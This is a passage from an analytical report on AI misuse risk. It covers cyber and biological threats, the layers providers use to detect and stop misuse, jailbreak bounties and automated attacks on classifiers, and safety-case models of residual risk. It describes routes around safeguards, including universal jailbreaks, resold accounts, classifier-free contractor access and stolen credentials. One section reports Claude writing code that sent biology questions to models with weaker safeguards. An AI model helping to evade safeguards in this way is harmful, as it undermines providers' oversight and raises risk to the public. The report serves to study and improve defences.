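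Anthropic selected and described these cases itself, and calls them its most notable and novel examples rather than typical misuse. They leave out attackers Anthropic failed to notice and those who used only other companies' models. The activist's success against 14 of 42 targets is therefore not a typical success rate for attackers with AI. None of the cyber cases involved Mythos-class models, so they cannot confirm or refute Anterola and colleagues' estimate for Mythos Preview.

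The cases also contain little information about financial losses. The activist exposed people's political opinions, which could seriously harm them, but the $500 billion baseline leaves out most harm of this kind. More automation did not always mean more damage. People still chose the targets and decided how to profit from them, and a human directed every step of several of the most serious attacks.

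### When ordinary losses become a catastrophe

Cybercrime is already catastrophic if a catastrophe means a large annual loss. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, counted economic damage of $20 billion a year as catastrophic, and one anonymous participant argued that attacks involving AI already cause far more than that. The state laws' test applies to the damage from a single incident. Under that test, AI could add tens of billions of dollars a year in losses without causing one catastrophe, because a successful attack of any of the first six types in Anterola and colleagues' table costs at most $4 million on average.

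A catastrophic loss is more likely when one attack can harm many victims at once. Suppose that 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing $4 million to an attack. If the attacks are independent, about ten firms suffer a loss in a typical year, for a total of about $40 million. If all 1,000 firms depend on the same software supplier, and an attack on it has a 1% chance a year of affecting them all, the expected loss is still $40 million a year. But the firms lose nothing in most years and $4 billion in about one year in a hundred. That loss could be even higher, because all the firms would need repair specialists at the same time.

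The theft of data from 200 customers of one software provider shows how such an attack could spread. The criminals wanted data to sell or use for extortion, but someone who wanted to destroy data might be able to use the same kind of access to damage many companies at once.

A computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another, can spread even further. In GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) study worms that destroy or lock data, like WannaCry and NotPetya. They say the main obstacle is developing "elite exploits", which can take control of widely used software remotely without the user doing anything. They estimate that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop such exploits, this would plausibly add billions of dollars in damage a year.

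A small group of security experts and forecasters took part in a pilot survey. When they assumed this capability was widely available, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their estimate of expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Because this was a pilot, the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

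AI might also make worms harder to stop. Scientific American reports on a prototype worm that can learn and does not depend on a single weakness. A software update can stop a worm that relies on one flaw, but a worm that can find others could keep spreading. The prototype was built in an isolated virtual environment, so it does not show how well such a worm would spread on the real internet.

Attacks on infrastructure could be even more costly, but they are much harder. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (Matthew van der Merwe, 2026) considers an attack that causes $100 billion in damage. Damage on that scale would require a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week, four orders of magnitude more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. Van der Merwe examined physical damage to equipment and a cascading blackout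 that attackers prolong, and found no single technical bottleneck. Operational demands appear to be the main obstacle. A test of one narrow skill would therefore be a poor way to detect that AI had made such an attack possible.

States with the necessary skills may be unwilling to use them for fear of retaliation. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), Paul Nakasone, a former director of the US National Security Agency, notes that the United States might respond outside cyberspace. The experts Axios interviewed tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack. Criminals may worry less about retaliation, and a ransomware campaign in 2022 led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency.

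*Sovereign by necessity?* cites a 2024 International Monetary Fund report that extreme cyber losses had quadrupled in size since 2017. This trend began before capable AI agents existed, so AI cannot have caused most of the increase. Still, the increase means that an estimate based on average losses from older attacks may be too low.

### Defenders with the same models

Anterola and colleagues' estimate of $67.9 billion includes no benefit from defensive AI, although a model that can find and exploit flaws can also help people fix them. They calculate that the total would fall to $43.1 billion if defenders prevented half of the added loss from the four low-skill types of attack, and to about $18.25 billion if defenders prevented all of it. They think defensive AI is most advanced against these common attacks, but present this as their own judgement.

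AI could also help defenders reduce the losses that already occur. Cutting the $500 billion baseline by about 14% would offset the whole $67.9 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues accept that the net effect of AI could be positive, but say confirming this would take more modelling and data.

Defenders could use AI to search their own software for vulnerabilities before attackers do, and one repair can protect everyone who installs it. Anterola and colleagues provide some evidence that AI can do this searching. They report that a system of AI agents called TitanCA found 203 confirmed, previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. Attackers can no longer count on such vulnerabilities staying secret, and worms have fewer to exploit as developers repair them.

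But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the update. An update can also help attackers, who can study it to find the flaw and then attack people who have not installed it. Anthropic lists this method among those common to opportunistic hackers. AI could help both attackers and defenders move faster, but a hospital or small government agency may still need weeks to test an update on equipment it cannot easily switch off.

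The balance between attackers and defenders may also depend on which skills improve first. An outside analysis cited by Anterola and colleagues puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits, but finds its advantage in discovering vulnerabilities less clear. This pattern would favour attackers, because they need a working exploit as well as a vulnerability, while defenders benefit most from discovering vulnerabilities.

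Early access to a strong model could give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get the same tools. But defenders include thousands of small firms and volunteer software developers, and a company that gives all of them access will find it harder to keep criminals out. The experts in GovAI's worm study disagreed about which release and safeguard policies would reduce the risk most.

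## How providers detect and stop misuse

A provider has several chances to stop someone who asks a model for help with a weapon. The model may refuse, a filter may block the answer, or staff may notice the account later and close it. The provider can then warn other AI companies or the police. The later steps are slower but usually draw on more information.

| Layer | Information it uses | Speed | Main gaps |
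|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The current conversation | Immediate | Prompts that defeat the training; harmful requests that look innocent |
| Real-time classifier | Prompts and answers as they pass | Immediate, with a slight delay to the answer | Requests split into innocent-looking parts; topics the provider leaves open |
| Later review of logs | Stored conversations, read as a whole | Hours to months | Conversations the provider did not store |
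| Account investigation | Linked accounts, connection data, history of use | Days to weeks | Users with a plausible reason for their questions |
| Account closure | Findings of the investigation | Immediate once staff decide | People who return under another name |
| Sharing with other companies | Findings of the investigation | After the investigation | Models that nobody monitors |
| Report to authorities | Whatever the provider hands over | After staff judge the threat serious enough | Cases below the provider's own threshold |

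The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) recommends combining several imperfect layers that fail for different reasons. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, only 1% get past both when their failures are independent, but 10% do when both miss the same requests.

### Before the answer arrives

Developers train a model to refuse by showing it examples of good refusals and rewarding the answers that reviewers prefer. This changes how the model responds but doesn't remove its knowledge. Some prompts, called jailbreaks, can still draw that knowledge out, and anyone able to retrain the model can undo the refusals. A universal jailbreak works on nearly all questions in a prohibited field. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that many effective universal jailbreaks were widely known and could get around the trained refusals of most current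 models.

Anthropic and other companies add a real-time classifier, a separate model that reads prompts and answers and blocks those in a prohibited category. A prompt that gets the main model to give a prohibited answer may not get past the classifier. But the classifier has to use little compute and run fast, because every user waits for it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that such filters can miss requests split into harmless-looking steps or spread over several accounts, and that they may block a lot of legitimate scientific work.

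Anthropic does not expect its classifiers to stop every harmful answer. It assumes that a novice would need months to make a biological weapon and would ask dozens of questions in that time, so a jailbreak that works only briefly or lowers the quality of the answers would be of limited use to them. The company admits that it might be wrong, since someone could get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help.

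Between May 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak against these classifiers. The contractors it pays to search criminal forums found none for sale, although they may not have had access to the right forums. Outside testers did find some universal jailbreaks and reported them privately, and Anthropic took longer to fix them than it had hoped.

Many of these testers take part in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses. Anthropic offers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Participants get a free account and try to extract useful answers to eight harmful biology questions, and an automated system grades the answers. On average, more than 100 people have been active each month. The bounty gives skilled people a reason to report a jailbreak instead of selling it, as long as criminals don't pay more.

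But human testers may miss some weaknesses. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built an automated system to attack its biological classifiers and compared it with that year's bounties. On the same eight questions and three generations of classifier, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic can now find weaknesses sooner, but an attacker who builds a similar system might too. After this result, a bounty programme that turns up few or no weaknesses is also weaker evidence that a classifier is secure.

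### Reading the logs later

A provider can also search stored conversations, which is usually called offline monitoring. Because no user is waiting for a reply, the provider can use a slower, more capable model and have it read a whole conversation instead of one exchange. This search could reveal a jailbreak that the real-time classifier missed.

Anthropic included offline monitoring in its safeguards plan of May 2025, but said in February 2026 that it had "de-emphasized" the measure because it had not found it "actionable enough to prioritize". It did not say whether the problem was too many false alarms, too few real cases or something else. The decision matters because a request split over many messages is easiest to recognise when someone reads the messages together.

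Anthropic has since done more monitoring of this kind, but it isn't clear that this covers its customers as a whole. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, reports that the company expanded offline monitoring to most of its internal use of AI agents. In September, Anthropic described a search through 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions". The search found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic therefore does search customers' past activity for particular purposes, but this doesn't show that it routinely checks everyone's.

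Later review also requires the provider to keep usable records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, about 50,000 contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models could use them without the blocking classifiers. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the logging of suspicious exchanges, so no reviewer saw them.

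After Anthropic discovered the problem, it had Claude Sonnet 5 review the raw transcripts, which contained about 133 million exchanges. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

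Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk. But it said that similar problems were now more likely to exist elsewhere, and it raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low". In a separate incident, Anthropic learned only from an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained unauthorised access to several models. For about two weeks, these included Claude Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers.

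### Ten plotters among 100 million accounts

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the people it is looking for are extremely rare. Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, of which ten belong to people plotting a biological attack. Its detector flags 99% of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else:

10 × 0.99 ≈ 10 plotters flagged

100,000,000 × 0.001 = 100,000 innocent accounts flagged

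That is about 10,000 innocent accounts for each plotter. At ten minutes per account, reviewing them all would take almost 17,000 hours, or more than eight years for one full-time employee. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would barely change the ratio, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.001% would leave 1,000 innocent accounts, or about 100 for each plotter.

A provider can get a similar improvement by checking the flagged accounts again. In the example below, the second check catches 95% of the plotters who reach it and the third catches 90%. Each wrongly keeps the flag on 1% of the innocent accounts.

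| Stage | Plotters remaining | Innocent accounts remaining | Innocent accounts per plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 10 | 100 million | 10 million |
| Automatic detector | 9.9 | 100,000 | about 10,000 |
| Review of account history | 9.4 | 1,000 | about 106 |
| Human investigation | 8.5 | 10 | about 1.2 |

On average, the extra checks remove between one and two plotters from the list investigators receive, but nearly half the people left on it are plotters.

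These figures assume that each check adds new information. If the second check only rereads the message that triggered the first, it will probably make many of the same mistakes. For example, if one model flags a virologist's legitimate question, another may well flag it too. If the second check cleared only half of the innocent accounts, 50,000 would remain flagged.

Account history helps providers distinguish between users who ask the same question. A student and a plotter might both ask how a virus spreads, but the student's other conversations are likely to include coursework and then move on to other subjects. The plotter might return to the subject after every refusal, or use an account linked to one the provider has already closed. The Frontier Model Forum notes that monitoring over time can identify someone who is systematically collecting information for a weapon, even if no single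 prompt would trigger a filter. Account history is less useful when the account is new or shared by many people.

A provider can also match its response to the strength of the evidence. Blocking one answer by mistake wastes a few minutes of a user's time, so a provider can do it on weak evidence. Closing an account is more serious, and a report to the police can do great harm to an innocent person. If the provider in the example reported everyone its first detector flagged, the police would receive the names of 100,000 people, only ten of whom would be plotters.

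### Five biological cases

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It believed it was the first company to publish such evidence. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, and it did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

| Case | Who was involved | Work | What the biological classifier did |
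|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Virologists using a reseller's platform, many with links to civilian or military institutions | Proposal to enhance a mosquito-borne virus | Blocked the requests |
| 2 | A researcher in a credible institutional setting | Planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models |
| 3 | A reseller's customer, applying for a state-associated laboratory | Grant application on how viruses related to smallpox evade immunity | Did not block it |
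| 4 | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Computer design of molecules based on animal venoms | Largely let it through |
| 5 | A researcher in a national programme | Computer redesign of toxins | Largely let it through |

Anthropic says what triggered its investigation for only the first case. In May 2026, its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposal presented the work as civilian research but placed it at a military institute, which led Anthropic to investigate further. Staff found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer its services. The developers had also built the platform to send a competitor's model any requests that Claude would refuse.

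Anthropic found the second case in the same month. The researcher had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, and the records suggested that the research group had physical samples of the virus. The classifiers on stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5. The classifiers did not stop the project, but they limited the researcher to weaker models, whose help with data analysis and study design Anthropic calls primarily clerical.

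The third customer got much more capable help, drafting an entire grant application with Claude Opus 5 in about an hour. The account belonged to a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together sent tens of thousands of messages in a few days. Anthropic traced the account's logins to infrastructure that a banned group of accounts had also used. That link may have exposed the account, but Anthropic does not say so.

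Intent stayed unclear mainly because each project had a legitimate use. The research in the first two cases could help scientists prepare for natural outbreaks or develop vaccines, although it could also produce a more dangerous virus. The third proposal aimed to weaken a virus, but knowing which genes help it evade the immune system would also help someone trying to strengthen it. The venom researcher wanted to develop painkillers and other medicines, but some of the collection's molecules were suited to causing paralysis.

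In the fifth case, the researcher told Claude to describe a bacterial toxin and viral proteins vaguely in official progress reports. This could indicate weapons work, but scientists may also be secretive about unpublished or government-funded research. Even an honest answer from the researcher might not show which explanation is right. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of scientists believed their research was basic or defensive.

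Anthropic closed the accounts in all five cases. In the fourth and fifth, it said it did so because the users had broken its rules on where people may use Claude. Such rules let a company act without proving what a scientist intends, but they would not apply to someone doing the same research in a supported country.

These cases involved trained researchers, several of them with state backing, rather than the novices in most uplift trials or Righetti's lone attackers. The classifier let through most of the work in the last two cases because Anthropic designed it to keep novices from making known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new molecules.

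However, the cases do not show that trained researchers account for most biological misuse. Anthropic selected them, as it did the cyber cases, and a novice who openly asked for a weapon and was refused would have made a less interesting case study. Anthropic regards openly stated malicious intent as a sign that a user is not very sophisticated.

### After an account is closed

A person whose account is closed may find another way to reach the model. In the first case, Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform and worked with partners to take down the networks that hid users' locations. The operator returned within days. Within weeks, the developers were using new subscriptions under new identities, and their customers could still reach Claude through other companies' services.

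The operator also changed the platform to send biology questions to models with weaker safeguards. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developers presented it as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. The virus research continued, and Claude helped edit some of the resulting documents.

Anthropic shared its findings with the other AI companies affected. This can help them recognise the same operator, but it prevents misuse only if they look for the activity and are willing to block it. Sharing also raises a privacy problem when the user is an ordinary scientist, because several companies may then treat that person as a suspect.

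### Telling the police

On July 25, 2026, the Wall Street Journal published an investigation into how OpenAI handled users who asked ChatGPT how to build biological weapons or make poisons. The Journal found hundreds of these users, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Some received instructions that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) dates an increase in dangerous questions to an upgrade of ChatGPT the previous summer.

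OpenAI banned the users' accounts but did not tell law enforcement, according to the Journal's unnamed sources, cited in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. The company said it reports conversations when it identifies an imminent and credible risk of harm.

That standard makes sense for someone who threatens to shoot people tomorrow but fits a biological plot less well. Someone who starts a year-long project may pose no imminent danger for months, and may have stopped asking the chatbot for help by the time they do. Credibility is also hard to judge, because a novelist, a frightened parent and a would-be poisoner can all ask similar questions.

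OpenAI's staff have also disagreed about when to report users to the authorities over other kinds of violence. According to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a summary of an earlier Journal report, the company typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year. Some employees wanted to refer more, while the legal team argued for users' privacy.

Banning an account does not always prevent its user from carrying out an attack. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems detected an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar in June 2025. The company banned the account but did not refer her to the police. In February 2026, according to Canadian police, she killed eight people and injured about 25 in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented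 the attack.

US law does not require AI companies to report most requests about biological weapons or poisons, according to an IBTimes UK article on the Journal's findings. Duties to report safety incidents may not cover these requests either. Anthropic's published compliance framework defines a "critical safety incident" as the theft or malicious alteration of a model's weights (its parameters), harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred, loss of control that causes death or injury, or certain kinds of deception by a model. An unsuccessful request for help with a weapon does not meet this definition.

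Companies differ in when they report misuse to authorities. In the first of its five biological cases, Anthropic told government authorities about the platform although it had no evidence of an imminent attack. Anthropic argued in its September report that learning of such research early could help governments prepare and, in extreme cases, lead to law enforcement action. A lower threshold for reporting could catch long projects in time, but it would also expose more innocent people to investigation.

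Police could realistically investigate a few hundred people who had explicitly asked how to make a weapon, but not 100,000 accounts flagged by an automatic detector. Even a few hundred mistaken visits would do real damage, though, and if people believe that an awkward question about poison could lead to a police visit, some will take sensitive medical or scientific questions to a model that nobody monitors. As a compromise, trained staff could review explicit requests and refer to the police only those accounts whose history also suggests preparation for an attack.

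### Vetted access for researchers

False alarms affect biologists most, because they have ordinary reasons to ask about dangerous organisms. Suppose one million of the 100 million accounts in the earlier example belong to biologists, and all 100,000 false alarms come from those accounts. One in ten biologists would then be wrongly flagged, even though the false-alarm rate for all users is only 0.1%.

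Companies are under pressure both to block misuse and to avoid refusing legitimate requests. The Decoder reports that OpenAI executives told staff the models should not refuse too often, because refusals could block health researchers. Anthropic restricts its leading model, Claude Fable, more heavily. According to The Irish Times' *One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust*, most biology and chemistry requests to Fable go to the older Opus 4.8 instead. A scientist who pays for Fable may therefore get a weaker model for their most important work.

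OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have programmes that check who a user is before giving access to advanced capabilities. In February 2026, Anthropic allowed one large life-sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from its biological classifiers. A few hundred other users had exemptions, not counting government staff with security clearances, who used a separate version of Claude on isolated networks.

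Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions at large organisations to individual employees who need them, instead of to the whole organisation. It still monitors exempt users and looks for stolen credentials that would let someone else use their access. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested building on the rules that pharmaceutical companies apply to staff who handle dangerous material.

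Vetting can also make monitoring of everyone else more accurate. If vetted scientists caused 80% of the false alarms in the example, removing them from the general pool would reduce the total from 100,000 to 20,000, and reviewers would have more time for each remaining case.

However, vetting confirms who someone is and where they work much more reliably than it reveals their intentions. Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax letters case, had good reason to handle anthrax at work. Several of the scientists in Anthropic's five cases also appeared to work at genuine institutions. A vetted person who turns to misuse may get more help than a stranger would, so exemptions still need monitoring.

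Vetting also burdens legitimate users. A large drug company can manage the paperwork and security checks, but a small university laboratory might not be able to, and an independent researcher may have no institution to vouch for them. Yet in September 2026, Anthropic concluded that vetted programmes were the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, because no classifier could reliably tell harmful from beneficial research. If other companies agree, access to the best scientific models may come to depend on belonging to an established institution in an approved country.

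### Why bans do not give a detection rate

A detection rate is the number of plotters a provider catches divided by the number who use its models. The provider knows roughly how many accounts it has banned, but not how many plotters it missed. A hundred banned plotters could be half of 200 or 1% of 10,000.

The number of bans doesn't reliably measure how many plotters a provider has caught, because it can include curious people, legitimate researchers and users who broke a rule about location. One person may also lose ten accounts, or a dozen people may use one reseller's account. If bans double from one year to the next, the provider may have become better at detection, attempts may have increased, or the provider may have adopted stricter rules.

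A provider could measure detection more directly by having testers behave like plotters and counting how many its staff notice. Bug bounties test only whether a classifier blocks an answer, not whether anyone investigates the account. Anthropic's review of contractor transcripts flagged 378 that came from red-teaming. Dividing 378 by the total number of red-teaming transcripts with harmful requests would give a detection rate for simulated misuse. The rate for real plotters would probably be lower, because testers often ask for harmful content openly, while a careful plotter would try to sound like a scientist.

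## How much safeguards lower the estimate

Safeguards can lower the risk of an attack in three ways. Blocking removes some of the help AI would have given. Delay and extra effort make people give up, because they have to keep finding new ways past a classifier or opening new accounts. Detection can expose a plotter, including one who would have tried without AI. Blocking and delay can at best cancel the risk AI adds, while detection could bring the total risk below what it would be if the models did not exist.

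### A formula for the remaining risk

Blocking and delay fit into one number, e, the share of AI's increase in risk that safeguards remove:

risk = baseline + (1 − e) × AI increase

In Righetti's simulation, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker is 0.15% today and 1.05% with unguarded AI that passes his two tests, so AI adds 0.90 percentage points. If safeguards remove nine-tenths of that increase, the probability is 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.24% a year. The value of 0.9 is illustrative, because nobody has measured e, the fraction of the increase that safeguards remove.

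A classifier's test results do not give e either, because e also depends on how many answers an attacker needs and how often they can retry. A classifier that blocks 99% of harmful requests could leave e near zero if attackers can keep rephrasing a request until it gets through. A classifier that blocks half could bring e close to one if an attacker needs every one of dozens of answers and has one try at each.

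Delay counts towards e even if every question eventually gets an answer. Righetti estimates that half the remaining people drop out each time a project doubles in length. By that estimate, safeguards that turned a three-month project into a six-month one would halve the number of people who finish.

### Getting below the baseline

Bringing the risk from 0.24% back to 0.15% requires stopping 37.5% of the remaining attempts, since 0.24 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.15. Monitored AI makes the world safer than no AI only if more than 37.5% are stopped. For example, the risk would be the same as with no AI if providers noticed half of all plotters and the police stopped three-quarters of the people reported to them.

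| Share of AI's increase removed (e) | Annual risk before any arrests | Share of remaining attempts to stop to reach the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 0.60% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.24% | 37.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.16% | 6% |

The break-even share in the last column depends on how many times AI multiplies the risk, not on the baseline risk. If both of Righetti's probabilities are ten times too high, the share is still 37.5%. The median estimates in the 2025 expert survey are 0.3% without the AI advance and 1.5% with it. With those medians, an e of 0.9 gives a risk of 0.42% and a break-even share of about 29%.

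Some of the remaining attackers would be much harder to catch than others. If safeguards remove nine-tenths of the increase from AI in every group in Righetti's summary table, biology PhDs account for about 45% of the remaining risk, because they could do much of the work without AI. Some of them may never ask a chatbot anything suspicious. If monitoring exposed none of the PhDs, the authorities could cut the remaining risk by 37.5% only by stopping about two-thirds of everyone else's attempts.

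There is some evidence that monitoring can detect trained people. The five biological cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) involved scientists who could probably have done much of their work without Claude. Anthropic did not accuse any of them of intending harm, although the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* describes them as researchers who used the models to develop such weapons. In at least one case, the research continued after Anthropic closed the accounts. The cases are therefore weak evidence that detecting such work stops an attack.

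By January 2027, Anthropic wants to have a largely or fully automated system that investigates patterns of misuse across many users. The system will investigate cyberattacks first, so any effect on the biological baseline will come later.

### Anthropic's case for "very low"

AI companies do not publish a value for e. Instead, they argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, sometimes by making a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model cannot give much dangerous help even without safeguards, and in a control case, that the safeguards keep the risk down.

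Anthropic used both in its February 2026 *Risk Report*. It argued that weaker models such as Claude Sonnet 4 would give attackers little help even with full access. It could not say this about Claude Opus 4.6, so its argument for that model depends on the safeguards.

Anthropic's central assumption is that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worries most about universal jailbreaks that don't make the answers worse. In May 2025, it expected such jailbreaks to be publicly available on no more than 10–20% of days.

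If answers were available one day in ten, e would not necessarily be 0.9. If each question depended on the result of the previous laboratory step, an attacker would wait about ten days for each answer, and thirty answers would take most of a year. Many people would give up. But an attacker who could ask all thirty questions on the same day would wait only about ten days in total.

Anthropic then considers eight routes to sustained help, one of which it redacts.

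| Route | Anthropic's argument | Its judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A publicly known universal jailbreak | None has come to its attention since May 2025 | Rare |
| A universal jailbreak the attacker discovers | Extensive testing finds few, and most seem to make the answers worse | Plausible |
| A secret jailbreak from someone else | Every buyer would have to keep it from Anthropic, and the purchase could expose the attacker | Unlikely |
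| A trusted user's exemption | Anthropic vets these users, monitors them and looks for stolen credentials | Unlikely, though not implausible |
| Theft of the model's weights | Its security would stop most attackers | Very challenging for most |
| A stolen copy that someone else distributes | The thief would have to spread it without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down | Unlikely |
| Harmless-looking questions that add up to real help | The design of the classifiers limits this tactic | Unlikely |

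The evidence is strongest for the first route, where Anthropic had about nine months of experience. For the last route, Anthropic relies on the design of its classifiers. Its claim about theft excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers.

Several unlikely routes can also add up to a substantial chance of success. If each of the eight routes gave a determined attacker an independent 2% chance of sustained help, the chance that at least one worked would be about 15%. About 15% of such attackers would then have unguarded AI, so e could be at most about 0.85.

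Anthropic concluded that its models' contribution to the risk was "very low but not negligible". It thought the same would be true of the whole industry if every developer had similar models and practices. It didn't give a probability. With Righetti's figures and an e of 0.9, AI would raise the annual probability of an epidemic by 0.09 percentage points, or about one extra epidemic every 1,100 years. A reader could reasonably call that very low or far too high, depending on how many people the epidemic would kill.

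### The August revision

Anthropic's next *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, corrected the first and raised its rating of the February risk to "low". The Next Web reports that Anthropic wrote that in February it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Contractors had used its models on these platforms without the blocking classifiers. Many of the vendors that hired the contractors did not screen applicants well enough to stop even a less sophisticated attacker, and Anthropic thought such an attacker could probably have got a job testing the models.

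This route is not among the seven published ones, so the conclusion would still have been wrong even with sound evidence on all seven. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports Anthropic's August rating for biological weapons as "low, but not negligible" and thinks that is reasonable for now.

The August report also gives some numbers, but they are for new weapons made by well-resourced programmes. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic puts the chance that a given group attempts such a weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses or accidentally releases the weapon at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. The overall range he reports is ten times higher, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit about ten such groups.

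The top of that range is about 0.2% a year. Mowshowitz thinks even this is too low, partly because Anthropic itself cites evidence that secret weapons programmes already exist. His point about the first step is strong for any government with such a programme, since that government has already made the attempt, but it doesn't show how often the later steps would follow.

### From hours of testing to expected harm

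In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show how a developer could quantify the effect of safeguards. They measure safeguards by how long an attacker would need to get past them, then estimate how many people would still be willing to spend that long.

The developer begins with a set of harmful requests that experts consider typical of one kind of attack. A paid red team tries to get answers to them. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). The result is a curve for each tester that relates hours of effort to the number of requests fulfilled.

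Bans would interrupt this work, so the developer tests them separately. It leaves the red team's accounts open but tells testers when it would have banned them, and adds time to their score for each ban. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account despite identity checks. If it takes two weeks and an attacker would be banned three times, the developer adds six weeks.

To turn time into harm, Clymer and colleagues use the formula

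R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage per success. The function p(t) gives the chance of success for someone who spends time t on the attack, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. Experts estimate these quantities first without AI and then with an unguarded model.

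Safeguards change p(t). If an attacker makes Q requests per day and needs E(r) extra days to get past the safeguards for r requests, then

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

For example, an attacker who sends an unguarded model three requests a day takes 30 days to send 90. If getting past safeguards adds 60 days, the attacker has the same chance of success after 90 days as after 30 days without safeguards.

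The table applies this to 100 invented attackers facing safeguards that triple the time they need.

| Time they are willing to spend | People | Success without AI | Success with unguarded AI | Success with guarded AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30 | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| 12 months | 10 | 4% | 12% | 6% |
| Expected successes | | 0.55 | 3.3 | 0.9 |

Without safeguards, AI adds 2.75 successes. Safeguards remove 2.4 of them, so e is about 0.87. Nearly all of this reduction comes from people who run out of patience. Among the most persistent people, AI still raises the chance of success by half, from 4% to 6%, even with safeguards.

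If all 100 attackers could copy a jailbreak from someone else, they would lose almost no time, and e would fall to nearly zero. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the developer to keep testing after release, buy jailbreaks on the black market, and correct any deployment within a month if the forecast risk is heading above an agreed limit.

To check whether responding within a month is fast enough, a developer can simulate a sudden failure of all safeguards. In a simulation with example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the limit, because attackers need time to finish their projects. But the one-month figure is arbitrary, and the developer would have to run the simulation again for each kind of attack.

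Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with less than $30,000 to spend, so Anthropic's top bounty of $45,000 would outbid any one novice. Someone with a jailbreak could still earn more by selling it to ten people for $5,000 each, but Anthropic points out that each additional buyer might report it, perhaps to claim the bounty.

This method is easier to challenge than Anthropic's verbal argument because critics can change an input and see how the estimate changes. It isn't necessarily more accurate, because nobody can observe how many attempts there are or how long attackers will persist. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters. They also assume that safeguards don't change the number of attempts. If fear of detection stops some people from trying, their method understates the benefit of safeguards.

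### Forecasts with safeguards in place

In a 2025 survey, Williams and colleagues asked experts directly how safeguards would affect the risk. In the scenario where AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the experts' median estimate was 1.25% a year. The experts then assumed that AI companies would keep the parameters of their frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, and that major economies would require makers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

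With both measures in force, the median estimate fell to 0.4%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the measures also brought the risk close to the baseline in a milder scenario, where AI had enabled only a tenth of non-experts to make the virus.

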